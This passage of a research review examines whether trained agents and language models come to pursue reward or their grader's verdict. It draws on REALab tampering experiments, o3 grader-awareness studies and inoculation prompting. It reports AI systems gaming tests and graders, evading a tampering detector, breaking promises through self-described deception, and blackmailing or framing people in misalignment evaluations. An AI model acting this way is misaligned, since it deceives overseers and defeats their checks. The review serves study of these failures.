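These agents' pursuit of corners, keys and crosses is therefore only weak evidence that values attach to outcomes. It does refute the simple idea that an agent trained to get reward will go on seeking reward in every setting. But it doesn't count against Cohen's argument, which excludes agents that never observe their reward. The experiments mainly show which feature of the world a network comes to pursue when several features predict reward. Often it isn't the one the designers had in mind. The CoinRun agent, for example, pursued neither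 the coin nor the reward. The Sokoban planners are similarly weak evidence that values attach to outcomes.

### Agents that can move their own reward

Experimenters can test whether an agent will pursue the reward signal only if the agent can reach it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world, built at DeepMind, where this is possible. The agent's task is to collect apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores its reward, and the agent learns from a reading of this distance. Unlike the agents in CoinRun and the mazes, it also observes the reading. It can change the reading by picking up or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one.

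Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, compared several training methods in this world. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
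|---|---|---|
| True reward, sent by a route the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval read from the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent that learned from reward readings went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The 6% in the first row is roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks without gaining anything from it.

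In the last two rows, a previously trained network took the place of a human supervisor and gave the agent a score for how good each action was, including its later consequences. The agent tried only to get a high score for its current action, so it had no reason to go looking for the blocks. With ordinary approval, it collected apples until its route took it past a block, which it then threw.

Decoupled approval removes this remaining incentive by changing which action gets the credit. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and the update applies only to the one it asked about. Suppose that throwing a block adds an amount c to the reading, whatever the agent asked about. The average update is then

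average of (approval + c) × ∇log π(query) = average of approval × ∇log π(query) + (average of c) × (average of ∇log π(query))

The last average is zero, so the corruption drops out of the average update, as a baseline does. The proof fails if tampering can raise the score of some queries more than others, for example if the agent could persuade a supervisor to approve of throwing blocks.

### Has the agent come to value the reading?

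The agent that carried off the blocks might have valued a high reading or the sight of two blocks far apart, or it might have learned a habit of carrying blocks because doing so had been rewarded. Its training method chose actions by their predicted total reward, so in one sense the agent was guided by reward. But it learned those predictions from experience with the blocks, and it could predict a high reward for picking up a block without any idea of what the block does. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that fails to keep it working.

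Comparing the two kinds of approval shows how the tampering arose. Both agents could reach the same blocks, and moving them had the same effect on the readings. Tampering was three times as common when the update credited the action that moved the block. We would expect this if reinforcement produces tampering and agents have no earlier desire for high numbers. The comparison doesn't show what an agent values after being rewarded for tampering thousands of times, when the habit might have grown into something more general.

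Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering, and it caught every instance by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that was penalised for detected tampering during training learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it escaped detection in 46% of episodes. Reinforcement could have built this routine in small steps without the agent ever representing the detector, because over a long period of further training, any movement that happened to escape detection earned more than one that didn't. The routine therefore doesn't show that the agent was trying to get a high reading without being caught, as a person who did the same thing would be.

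A more recent experiment gives a reason to doubt that such agents are trying to get as much reward as possible. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO on two tasks had a built-in signal of satisfied needs that they could refill themselves. The total reward from this signal had a provable upper limit, and solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks, the agents refilled the signal instead of solving the task. They did worse than agents with no such signal, but a modest penalty for each refill got them to solve the task again.

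An agent that understood its reward and planned to maximise it would have solved the task without giving up reward. The PPO agents apparently learned a behaviour that was easier to find, which suggests a reinforced habit. They could also have come to value the satisfied state for itself. That would make them reward-directed in a narrow sense, because they would be pursuing one part of their reward even when this lowered the total.

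A version of outcome devaluation could help separate these possibilities in REALab. After training an agent to carry off the blocks, experimenters could freeze its weights and stop the blocks from affecting the reading. If the agent kept carrying them off, it would be acting out of habit. If it stopped, they could offer it a different device that stored the reading in the angle of a single block, which REALab already supports. An agent that had come to value the reading itself should learn from its observations to turn that block, without further weight updates. A simple agent might fail because it lacked the ability, so experimenters would first have to check that it could work out how to use a new device to get apples.

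## Do language models pursue the grader's verdict?

The agents in REALab could move the blocks that stored their reward, but their training had not taught them the concept of reward. A language model learns that concept in pretraining, so it can reason about its grader from the first update of reinforcement learning. Researchers have to measure whether this reasoning influences its decisions.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that many language models write out before they act, which is evidence they can't get from a maze agent.

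### What models write about their graders

In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a model for an odd number, but data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model's reasoning explicitly prioritized the grader over the user. The model was a late *checkpoint*, a copy saved partway through training, from a run that contributed to OpenAI's o3 model.

The researchers chose this example for effect, but the behaviour wasn't rare. Across their tests of this kind, an early and a late checkpoint reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42%. When the checkpoints could run commands, they searched for grading material in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. A search doesn't by itself show an intention to cheat, since a programmer who only wanted to know what a job required might do the same.

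Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about graders, or about any other feedback or oversight from outside the story that a task presents. Their post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, reports that metagaming increased over part of o3's training, in alignment tests, capability tests and games. A critical response, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes their observation that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period. Successful cheating is therefore unlikely to be the main reason metagaming spread. Metagaming may have helped the model succeed honestly, for example by guessing which format a hidden test expects. It may also have appeared in successful answers without contributing to them, since training that credits every part of a successful answer equally would reinforce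 it anyway.

Højmark and colleagues say that an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), contained many examples of models reasoning about how to pass coding tests and get a high score. They add that the study's alignment training carried over much less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

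They also collect evidence from Anthropic's published reports on its Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which resembles switching the trash robot's pattern to "button dead". This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation was contributing to what the model did.

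A reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process itself. For this possibility, Højmark and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), an investigation of reward tampering. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for the testing organisation METR and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

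Written reasoning is a poor measure of how strongly a model pursues its grader's verdict. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and a long chain of reasoning may contain several considerations that favor different actions. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about the grader.

### Planting opposite beliefs

To plant a false belief, the researchers describe an invented world in which the belief is true. A language model breaks the description into facts and expands these into about 4,600 articles, memos, training manuals and discussion threads, roughly 10 million tokens. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text, much as in pretraining. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) had used such documents to teach models what reward models prefer, and the models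 then behaved in line with those preferences.

Most of the planted beliefs concern three choices of style in the programming language Python:

- building a list in one compact expression, called a list comprehension, or in an explicit loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

The researchers chose these because none has a correct answer. Each document describes what one party prefers: an automatic grader at OpenAI, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or EU law, which serves as a comparison because it should matter little to a coding model. The documents never show an AI model complying with a preference, because the model under study might simply imitate the example.

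An early version that described only one party failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents about an EU rule in favour of list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the rule, and wrote list comprehensions. The final version therefore gives two parties opposite preferences, with half the documents for each, and swaps the preferences between the two copies. The score for a style is

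gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the style and the other party doesn't) − logit(rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p, using natural logarithms. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 95% to 99%, for example, counts about four times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

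### A check on models with known loyalties

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to serve a different party. For each one, they told gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, to act for one party in tasks where the parties disagreed. They kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning to present acting for that party as the model's own aim, and trained the model on the edited attempts.

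On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models was loyal to. For example, when the documents said that the grader and users disagreed, the model loyal to the grader used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader was the one who wanted them.

The result was weaker for the model loyal to users, whose gap still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved the gap towards users in every set, so the measurement correctly showed the direction of the change. The meaning of an absolute gap is less certain. The researchers also warn that they trained these loyalties on relatively little data, which probably taught surface patterns, and that a preference acquired over a long training run might behave differently.

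### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's capability training, which included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. For each set, checkpoint and pair of parties, they calculated the gap from about 1,800 answers.

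Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader trended upward during training, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. In each case, the probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one was 1.000. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, and the corresponding probabilities were 0.623, 0.980 and 0.835. The late checkpoint had therefore not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

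The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. But on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability of a rise relative to users was 0.171, so the gap probably shrank.

These probabilities account for chance in the answers but not for differences between training runs, because the researchers trained only one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. More importantly, all four checkpoints come from a single reinforcement learning run, so the experiment can't show how often such a rise occurs.

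Højmark and colleagues also checked several other possible causes of the rise.

| Possible cause | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The late checkpoint reasons for longer | Compare answers with reasoning of similar length | The late gap is still larger |
| It brings the documents to mind more often | Keep only answers that correctly recall a party's preference | The probability of a rise stays at 0.997 or more for every pair with the grader, but few early answers remain |
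| It learned the documents better | Ask directly which party prefers what | All four checkpoints know the grader's preference almost perfectly |
| Log-odds exaggerate small changes | Use ordinary percentages | The trend is the same |
| It finds the documents about other parties less believable | Ask the early and late checkpoints to rate documents for realism from 1 to 20 | Ratings fall by 0.2 to 0.9 points, about equally for every party |

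The second check is weaker than one would expect from its probability. On the ten task sets the researchers added for o3, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met the condition.

Another possible explanation is that a model thinks more about software as it gets better at programming, and graders are more closely associated with software than company leaders are. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so.

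### Keeping a promise for the grader's sake

Because quotation marks matter little, Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with preferences about honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences.

The model then gets a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and each rate is based on about 300 attempts. The last column gives the log-odds gap calculated from these rates.

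| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning from documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, perhaps because it already acted as if this were true. The checkpoint did keep its promise after learning from documents that said the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished.

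The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty makes any model more honest, no matter who the documents say wants it. This could explain the fall in both rates but not the difference between them. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, they again found a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

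When the late checkpoint believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promises. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have learned little about what it would do under a different grader.

### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two more models for the study. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests without checking how they did so. Both learned to edit the test files. This might have been a narrow habit, like the boat's endless circling in CoastRunners. If so, it would not make the models respond to graders' opinions of list comprehensions.

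Højmark and colleagues gave both models and their unmodified versions the same documents about coding style, which never mentioned cheating. They measured how far the rate of list comprehensions in short Python tasks moved towards the grader's preference, using about 1,000 answers from each trained copy. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

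These averages come from one style in one set of tasks. The other two styles showed the same trend in those tasks, and the cheating models generally leaned further towards the grader in the other sets too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5, which almost never used one of the styles in any version of the promise-breaking task.

The large difference between the models may reflect how much each learned from its training. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to learn to seek reward and reasoned about it more openly. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, so they may have influenced a model from another company less.

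Both models were trained with a reward they could earn by cheating. The result therefore shows that training which reinforces cheating can teach a broader sensitivity to graders, but not that training with a sound grader would have the same effect.

### A cheaper test gives a different answer

The researchers also tried stating the parties' preferences in the prompt, without any documents. As a check, they told a model to serve one party above all, and its answers revealed which party. But the models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about each party's wishes.

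Both o3 checkpoints again favoured the grader's preferences, but the gap didn't consistently grow from the early checkpoint to the late one. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the gap went from 50 to 48 points against the leadership and from 56 to 69 against users. When they appeared in the system's or developer's instructions, the gaps were larger at the early checkpoint. A newer model, gpt-5.5, had gaps of 19 and 40 points in favour of the grader, which became −9 and −5 when the researchers added a single line hinting at a hidden purpose.

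Højmark and colleagues blame metagaming, in which a capable model may recognize that a prompt naming rival authorities is a test and then reason about what the tester wants. The late checkpoint did more of this reasoning. It was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its values. Planted beliefs avoid the metagaming problem because the prompt contains no conflict for the model to notice. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model questioned whether the planted information was true, although a model could have doubts without writing them down.

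The researchers favour the document method partly because it shows the increase they expected, so that increase can't also count as evidence that they were right to expect it. They also needed many revisions to get the method working, and they acknowledge that if it finds no reward-seeking in a new model, that might only mean the documents were poor. Two results give better reasons to trust the method. The increase was concentrated in comparisons involving the grader, and the method identified the cheating models, which the researchers had not built themselves.

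### After safety training

The o3 that OpenAI released is a different model from the late checkpoint, and in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* it scored lower than both training checkpoints. A commenter thought this was probably because of safety training. The commenter also quoted an observation from the metagaming work that reasoning about reward increased again when models received more capability training after safety training. Safety training might weaken a model's interest in its grader or only teach the model to hide that interest, and either could produce a lower score.

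### Is the grader a clue to what people want?

The model that obeyed an EU rule to please OpenAI's leadership took the EU's preference as evidence of what the leadership wanted. A well-meaning model might likewise take the grader's preferences as evidence of what another party wants. The paired documents state the other party's wishes directly, so that the model doesn't have to infer them from the grader's.

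But the model faces a conflict only if it remembers both preferences when it acts. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, didn't recall that the leadership liked double ones, and used single ones. In four sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints' reasoning hardly ever mentioned any party except the grader. A model that remembers only one preference might follow it because it seems to be a mark of good code.

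Selective recall could be a sign of a model's values. The model loyal to OpenAI's leadership stated the leadership's preference correctly almost every time, but EU law's preference in only 27% of answers. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time. The model could therefore learn the information, but tended to neglect or override it when the leadership wanted the opposite. If the o3 checkpoints neglect users' preferences for a similar reason, their poor recall is part of their reward-seeking.

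The promise-breaking task provides clearer evidence against the well-meaning explanation. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, called its own plan "explicit deception", and then carried it out. The researchers chose this transcript to illustrate their point, and other cases are less clear. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes a model that often argues its way to the conclusion that its developers wanted the misaligned action. Such a model may still give the developers' wishes some weight, or it may have learned to write justifications that don't affect its choice.

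### Is a good verdict a means to something else?

A model might seek good verdicts to avoid retraining or to gain influence later. The contrastive test can't distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake, because both will side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say the two may be hard to tell apart.

The cheating models are weak evidence against a hidden purpose. Training on coding tests made them more sensitive to graders, and nothing in that training obviously rewarded a long-term plan, so a further purpose would have to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining. It is simpler to assume there is no such purpose, but a model could already have had one and discovered during training that pleasing graders served it.

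Researchers could test this more directly with the same kind of documents. They could teach one copy of a model that its training has ended permanently, and another that the grader's next verdict will determine how developers retrain it, while telling both what the grader prefers. The first copy should side with the grader much less often than the second if the model seeks approval to avoid retraining, but the two should behave similarly if it wants approval for its own sake.

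### Or is it a habit of reasoning?

The third possibility is that training rewarded a style of writing that mentions graders, and the model now repeats that style. This fits the fact that metagaming grew while successful cheating stayed rare. It also fits the comparison between the early and late checkpoints. The late checkpoint reasoned more about how tests work, but in most of the tests that relied on prompts or transcripts, it was no more likely to state that it was trying to satisfy a grader, or to act as if it were.

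A mere habit of mentioning graders can't explain the contrastive results, because the two copies of each checkpoint had learned different things about the parties' preferences and their code changed to match. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Fable 5 also counts against this explanation. Suppressing the representation lowered the model's reward, which shouldn't have happened if the representation played no part in the model's decisions.

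A more capable habit could explain both. The model may have learned to predict what the grader would reward and then do it, just as Gwern's lever-pulling network learned to find the lever that gave reward. Such a routine makes behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader, so it meets Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. To count as a learned value, it would also have to steer the model across many kinds of situation. Evidence that it does is limited, because nearly all of the contrastive tests use short programming tasks similar to those where training rewarded the routine. The tests also measure sensitivity to what the grader prefers, so they don't show whether a model would pursue a high number in a file that no grader had approved.

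## Can the same reward teach different values?

If credit assignment strengthens whatever produced a rewarded action, developers could influence a model's values without changing its rewards, by changing how the model understands the actions that earn them.

Turner gives the example of seeing that a friend has complimented something he wrote. If he thinks that he feels good because of the compliment, he expects to want approval more. So he thinks instead about what led to the compliment, such as months of careful thought and a moment when he noticed his confusion, hoping to reinforce those habits. He admits that he has no tight argument that attention redirects credit in this way.

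Two trained networks should be able to take the same action, get the same reward and still acquire different values because they understood the action differently. The update rule permits this because the direction of each update depends on how the network computed the action. A policy network can't use Turner's trick of reinterpreting a reward after it arrives, because it never receives the reward as an input, so the two networks must differ in how they understand the action while they act. Experimenters can create this difference through the prompt, earlier training, or the reasoning that comes before an answer.

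### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained language models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that made cheating possible. The models learned about the cheats from their prompts or from invented documents. One cheat ended the program with a success code before any test ran, and another rewrote the test report to record a pass.

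The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later study, describes the Anthropic results as strong and consistent across all the evaluations, which included tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader bad behaviour, as it did here, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*.

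MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then told the models in the training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the broader misbehaviour. This method is called *inoculation prompting*, and the team found it the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described two ways to cheat. In some runs they added the instruction "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They ran each version of the training five times.

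The misalignment score was the average of ten measures. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a human colleague for a trading violation, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. Models that learned to cheat without the added instruction became more misaligned, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

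This comes close to testing the prediction directly, because the tasks and the rewarded cheats were the same and only the prompt differed. Plausibly, a model that cheats against its user's wishes uses some representation of acting badly, which the update strengthens, while a model with permission to cheat relies more on a representation of following instructions. The experiment didn't test for these representations inside the network.

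### Other models spread the cheating less

The size of the effect varies widely between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with four open models. Most runs produced cheating, but misalignment was inconsistent. The worst models that had learned about the cheats from their prompts averaged a misalignment rate of only about 4–6%. One model that had learned about the cheats from documents framed its colleague in 65% of attempts but did something misaligned in only 4% of the tests involving a monitoring system.

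Inoculation didn't clearly help these models. Golechha and colleagues compared different prompts, and one that asked the model to hack led to the highest average misalignment. They agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this.

They found a hint that what a model thinks while cheating affects how misaligned it becomes. When they penalised a 32-billion-parameter model for drifting from its original policy, it learned to cheat while claiming in its written reasoning to solve the problem properly. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the cheat and became more misaligned. But the penalty also limits how much training can change a model, which could reduce misalignment by itself. Among the most misaligned runs of a smaller model, the misalignment rates were almost equal, at 4.3% with the penalty and 4.0% without it.

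### Spanish in capital letters

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published papers with the same main title in October 2025. Both used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. This is like a policy gradient update that gives every example the same positive advantage, except that the answers come from a dataset instead of the model's own attempts.

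In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that instruction, often still in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters. The example answers were the same in all three cases.

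In another experiment, they changed what an instruction meant to a smaller model by first teaching it to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. An instruction that relied on one of these associations kept the matching habit from spreading only after the model had learned the association. The prompt's wording stayed the same, so the effect must have come from what the model had learned about those words.

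Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the training examples less surprising. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the gradient of that answer's log-probability with respect to its log-odds is 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 0.02 to 0.90 therefore cuts the initial gradient from 0.98 to 0.10. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change in ways that affect other prompts.

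Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They trained models on data that taught a useful skill along with a fault, such as writing code that passes only the visible test. Instructions that produced more of the fault before training generally prevented more of it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure it. The method predicted nothing for one model that didn't already follow instructions.

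The wording also mattered in ways that are hard to explain. In one of their experiments, a model trained on conversations in which the user was always right learned to agree even with wrong answers. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, but "respond as if" was much less effective. This suggests that either small differences in wording can greatly change the model's understanding, or something besides understanding also affects what it learns.

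### Learning to cheat from correct answers

The prediction also implies that a model might learn something bad from doing the right thing. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They had a model solve programming tasks under a prompt that encouraged cheating, and kept only the attempts that ended in an honest solution. They then trained the model on these attempts with the encouragement removed from the prompt.

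The trained model cheated more, even on tasks from the same distribution as its training tasks. Every final answer it had learned from was meant to be honest, so the extra cheating probably came from the reasoning that led to those answers. A grader that checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong with the data.

The explanation does not fit every example neatly. Azarbal and colleagues found that only half of the examples mentioned a test case in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Most of the reasoning looked innocent, but the encouraging prompt may have left subtler traces in the text, and the model could have learned from these even where the reasoning never explicitly mentioned cheating. The dataset had only 146 examples, so the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three cheats that their automatic judge had missed.

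The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, and its examples came from a prompt chosen to produce suspicious reasoning. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a perfect grader, such reasoning would increase only if it was already fairly common or helped the model succeed. Still, the experiment shows that grading answers perfectly does not guarantee what the model learns from them.

### Alice and Bob

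Barzdukas and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test the effect of the starting model. To create that model, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, until it answered as each of two characters, Alice and Bob, about half the time. Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. For the fine-tuning, the researchers wrote 1,500 example answers from 375 questions, with half the answers for each character.

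They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The table shows the effect, averaged over five runs.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on A |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as Alice | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Correct on questions labelled A | 40% | 63% |
| Correct on questions labelled B | 40% | 0% |

The reward strengthened Alice as a whole, including her refusal to answer B, which the training had never rewarded. It could instead have strengthened a general skill of answering questions, which would have helped with B too, since the underlying questions were the same under both labels. Training on B instead produced Bob. The same pattern appeared in three other models and when the two characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

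A more complex mixture included behaviour that depended on the year. Training on questions marked 2025 improved the model's answers to those questions, but the model still underperformed on questions marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 questions fixed its answers for that year but not for 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model one year at a time would never fix its answers for the following year.

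The characters behave differently, but nothing shows that they have different motives. In the main experiment, each answer also began with the character's name, which gave the update an easy way to shift the model between characters. The model's motives in ordinary training would have no such label and would share much more of their underlying computation. Young, writing for Geodesic, calls these models synthetic and hopes for more natural examples. The results do show that, in a real network, rewarding one behaviour can also strengthen a whole set of others that the starting model had bundled with it. This makes the rich-get-richer effect more worrying, because whatever is bundled with the most common successful pattern could be strengthened too.

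### Does the instruction become a trigger?

Inoculation prompting may work for a more mundane reason. The model may learn the bad behaviour just as thoroughly, but learn to show it only when the instruction is present. A test without the instruction would then miss the behaviour.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose a model's log-odds of cheating are the sum of two tendencies, a general one that always counts and one that counts only when the prompt contains a certain instruction. The general tendency starts at −4, which gives a 2% chance of cheating. Training then raises the total to 3, or a 95% chance. Both tendencies are active whenever the instruction is present, so each update raises them equally, just as training raised the weights for the trash and the radio.

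| Instruction in training | Its initial effect | General tendency after training | Cheating without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 95% |
| Irrelevant to cheating | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Permission to cheat | 5 | −3 | 5% |

The irrelevant instruction reduces cheating only because it becomes a trigger. The permission reduces it far more because it already explains most of the cheating, so the model's general tendency to cheat barely has to rise. In both cases, the model still cheats 95% of the time when the instruction is present. So if an inoculated model misbehaves under its old instruction, that doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing relevant instructions with irrelevant ones is more informative.

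The published comparisons count against the pure trigger explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the fault, such as a ban on the programming language C#, did much worse than instructions that asked for the fault. When Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, neither a meaningless marker in the prompt nor a sentence about coding that didn't mention the fault prevented broad misalignment. Their models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" kept writing insecure code after the instruction was removed, although the broader misalignment had largely disappeared, so not everything the models learned depended on the instruction being present.

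But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models with a wider range of prompts and found that triggers do form. The models trained on insecure code with the "evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when told only to be truth-seeking, a request that had no such effect on the original model. Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. When asked its name in the format of those examples, a model trained without inoculation said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this answer in most runs. Restoring the instruction at test time brought the rate close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back in many cases.

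A model that understood the instruction as an explanation of its behaviour shouldn't respond this way to the opposite instruction, so this model seems to have learned partly from the wording. Results differed greatly between runs, and a second inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so the strength of the effect is hard to predict.

The effect may be weaker in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. When they repeated the training instruction at test, about 12% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with about 22% after training on the other model's. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers.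 Using a model's own answers also helped with a second model but not a third. All of these experiments still used supervised fine-tuning.

### Beliefs taught in advance

One way to rule out a trigger is to change the model's understanding before training begins and leave the prompts unchanged. Jose and Stastny did this with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model approved of hacking when asked directly, defended this view in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

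Reinforcement learning still made the model broadly misaligned. The four models trained this way scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five that had learned to cheat without documents or inoculation. The documents had raised misalignment somewhat before reinforcement learning, mainly on the blackmail test, but the gap between the two groups remained with that test excluded.

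On its own, this result favours the trigger explanation, because documents leave no instruction in the prompt for the model to depend on. Jose and Stastny instead think that pretraining had built a strong association between reward hacking and bad character, and that the documents changed it only superficially and may even have strengthened it.

Their second experiment supports their interpretation. They wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an association the model didn't already have. A model trained on these documents gave consequence-based answers to moral questions much more often after it learned to cheat. Learning to cheat didn't have this effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, and the documents alone had little effect. The same kind of reward for the same kind of cheating had therefore taught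 the two cheating models different things, and there was no special instruction that could have become a trigger.

This is the clearest evidence from reinforcement learning for the prediction, though it comes from one model and one set of tasks. It also narrows what "understanding" can mean, because the model's stated beliefs about hacking poorly predicted what it learned from hacking. The associations its network used while it cheated seem to have mattered more, and questioning the model didn't reveal them.

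### Choosing what to reinforce

A developer who wants to reinforce honest work has to consider the whole attempt, including the prompt and the reasoning. In the perfect-labels experiment, the model produced answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating, and training reinforced them under a neutral prompt. A follow-up method for reinforcement learning, which Azarbal calls recontextualization, reverses this mismatch. The model produces answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training reinforces them under a more tolerant prompt. The good behaviour should then spread to prompts where the model might otherwise have misbehaved.

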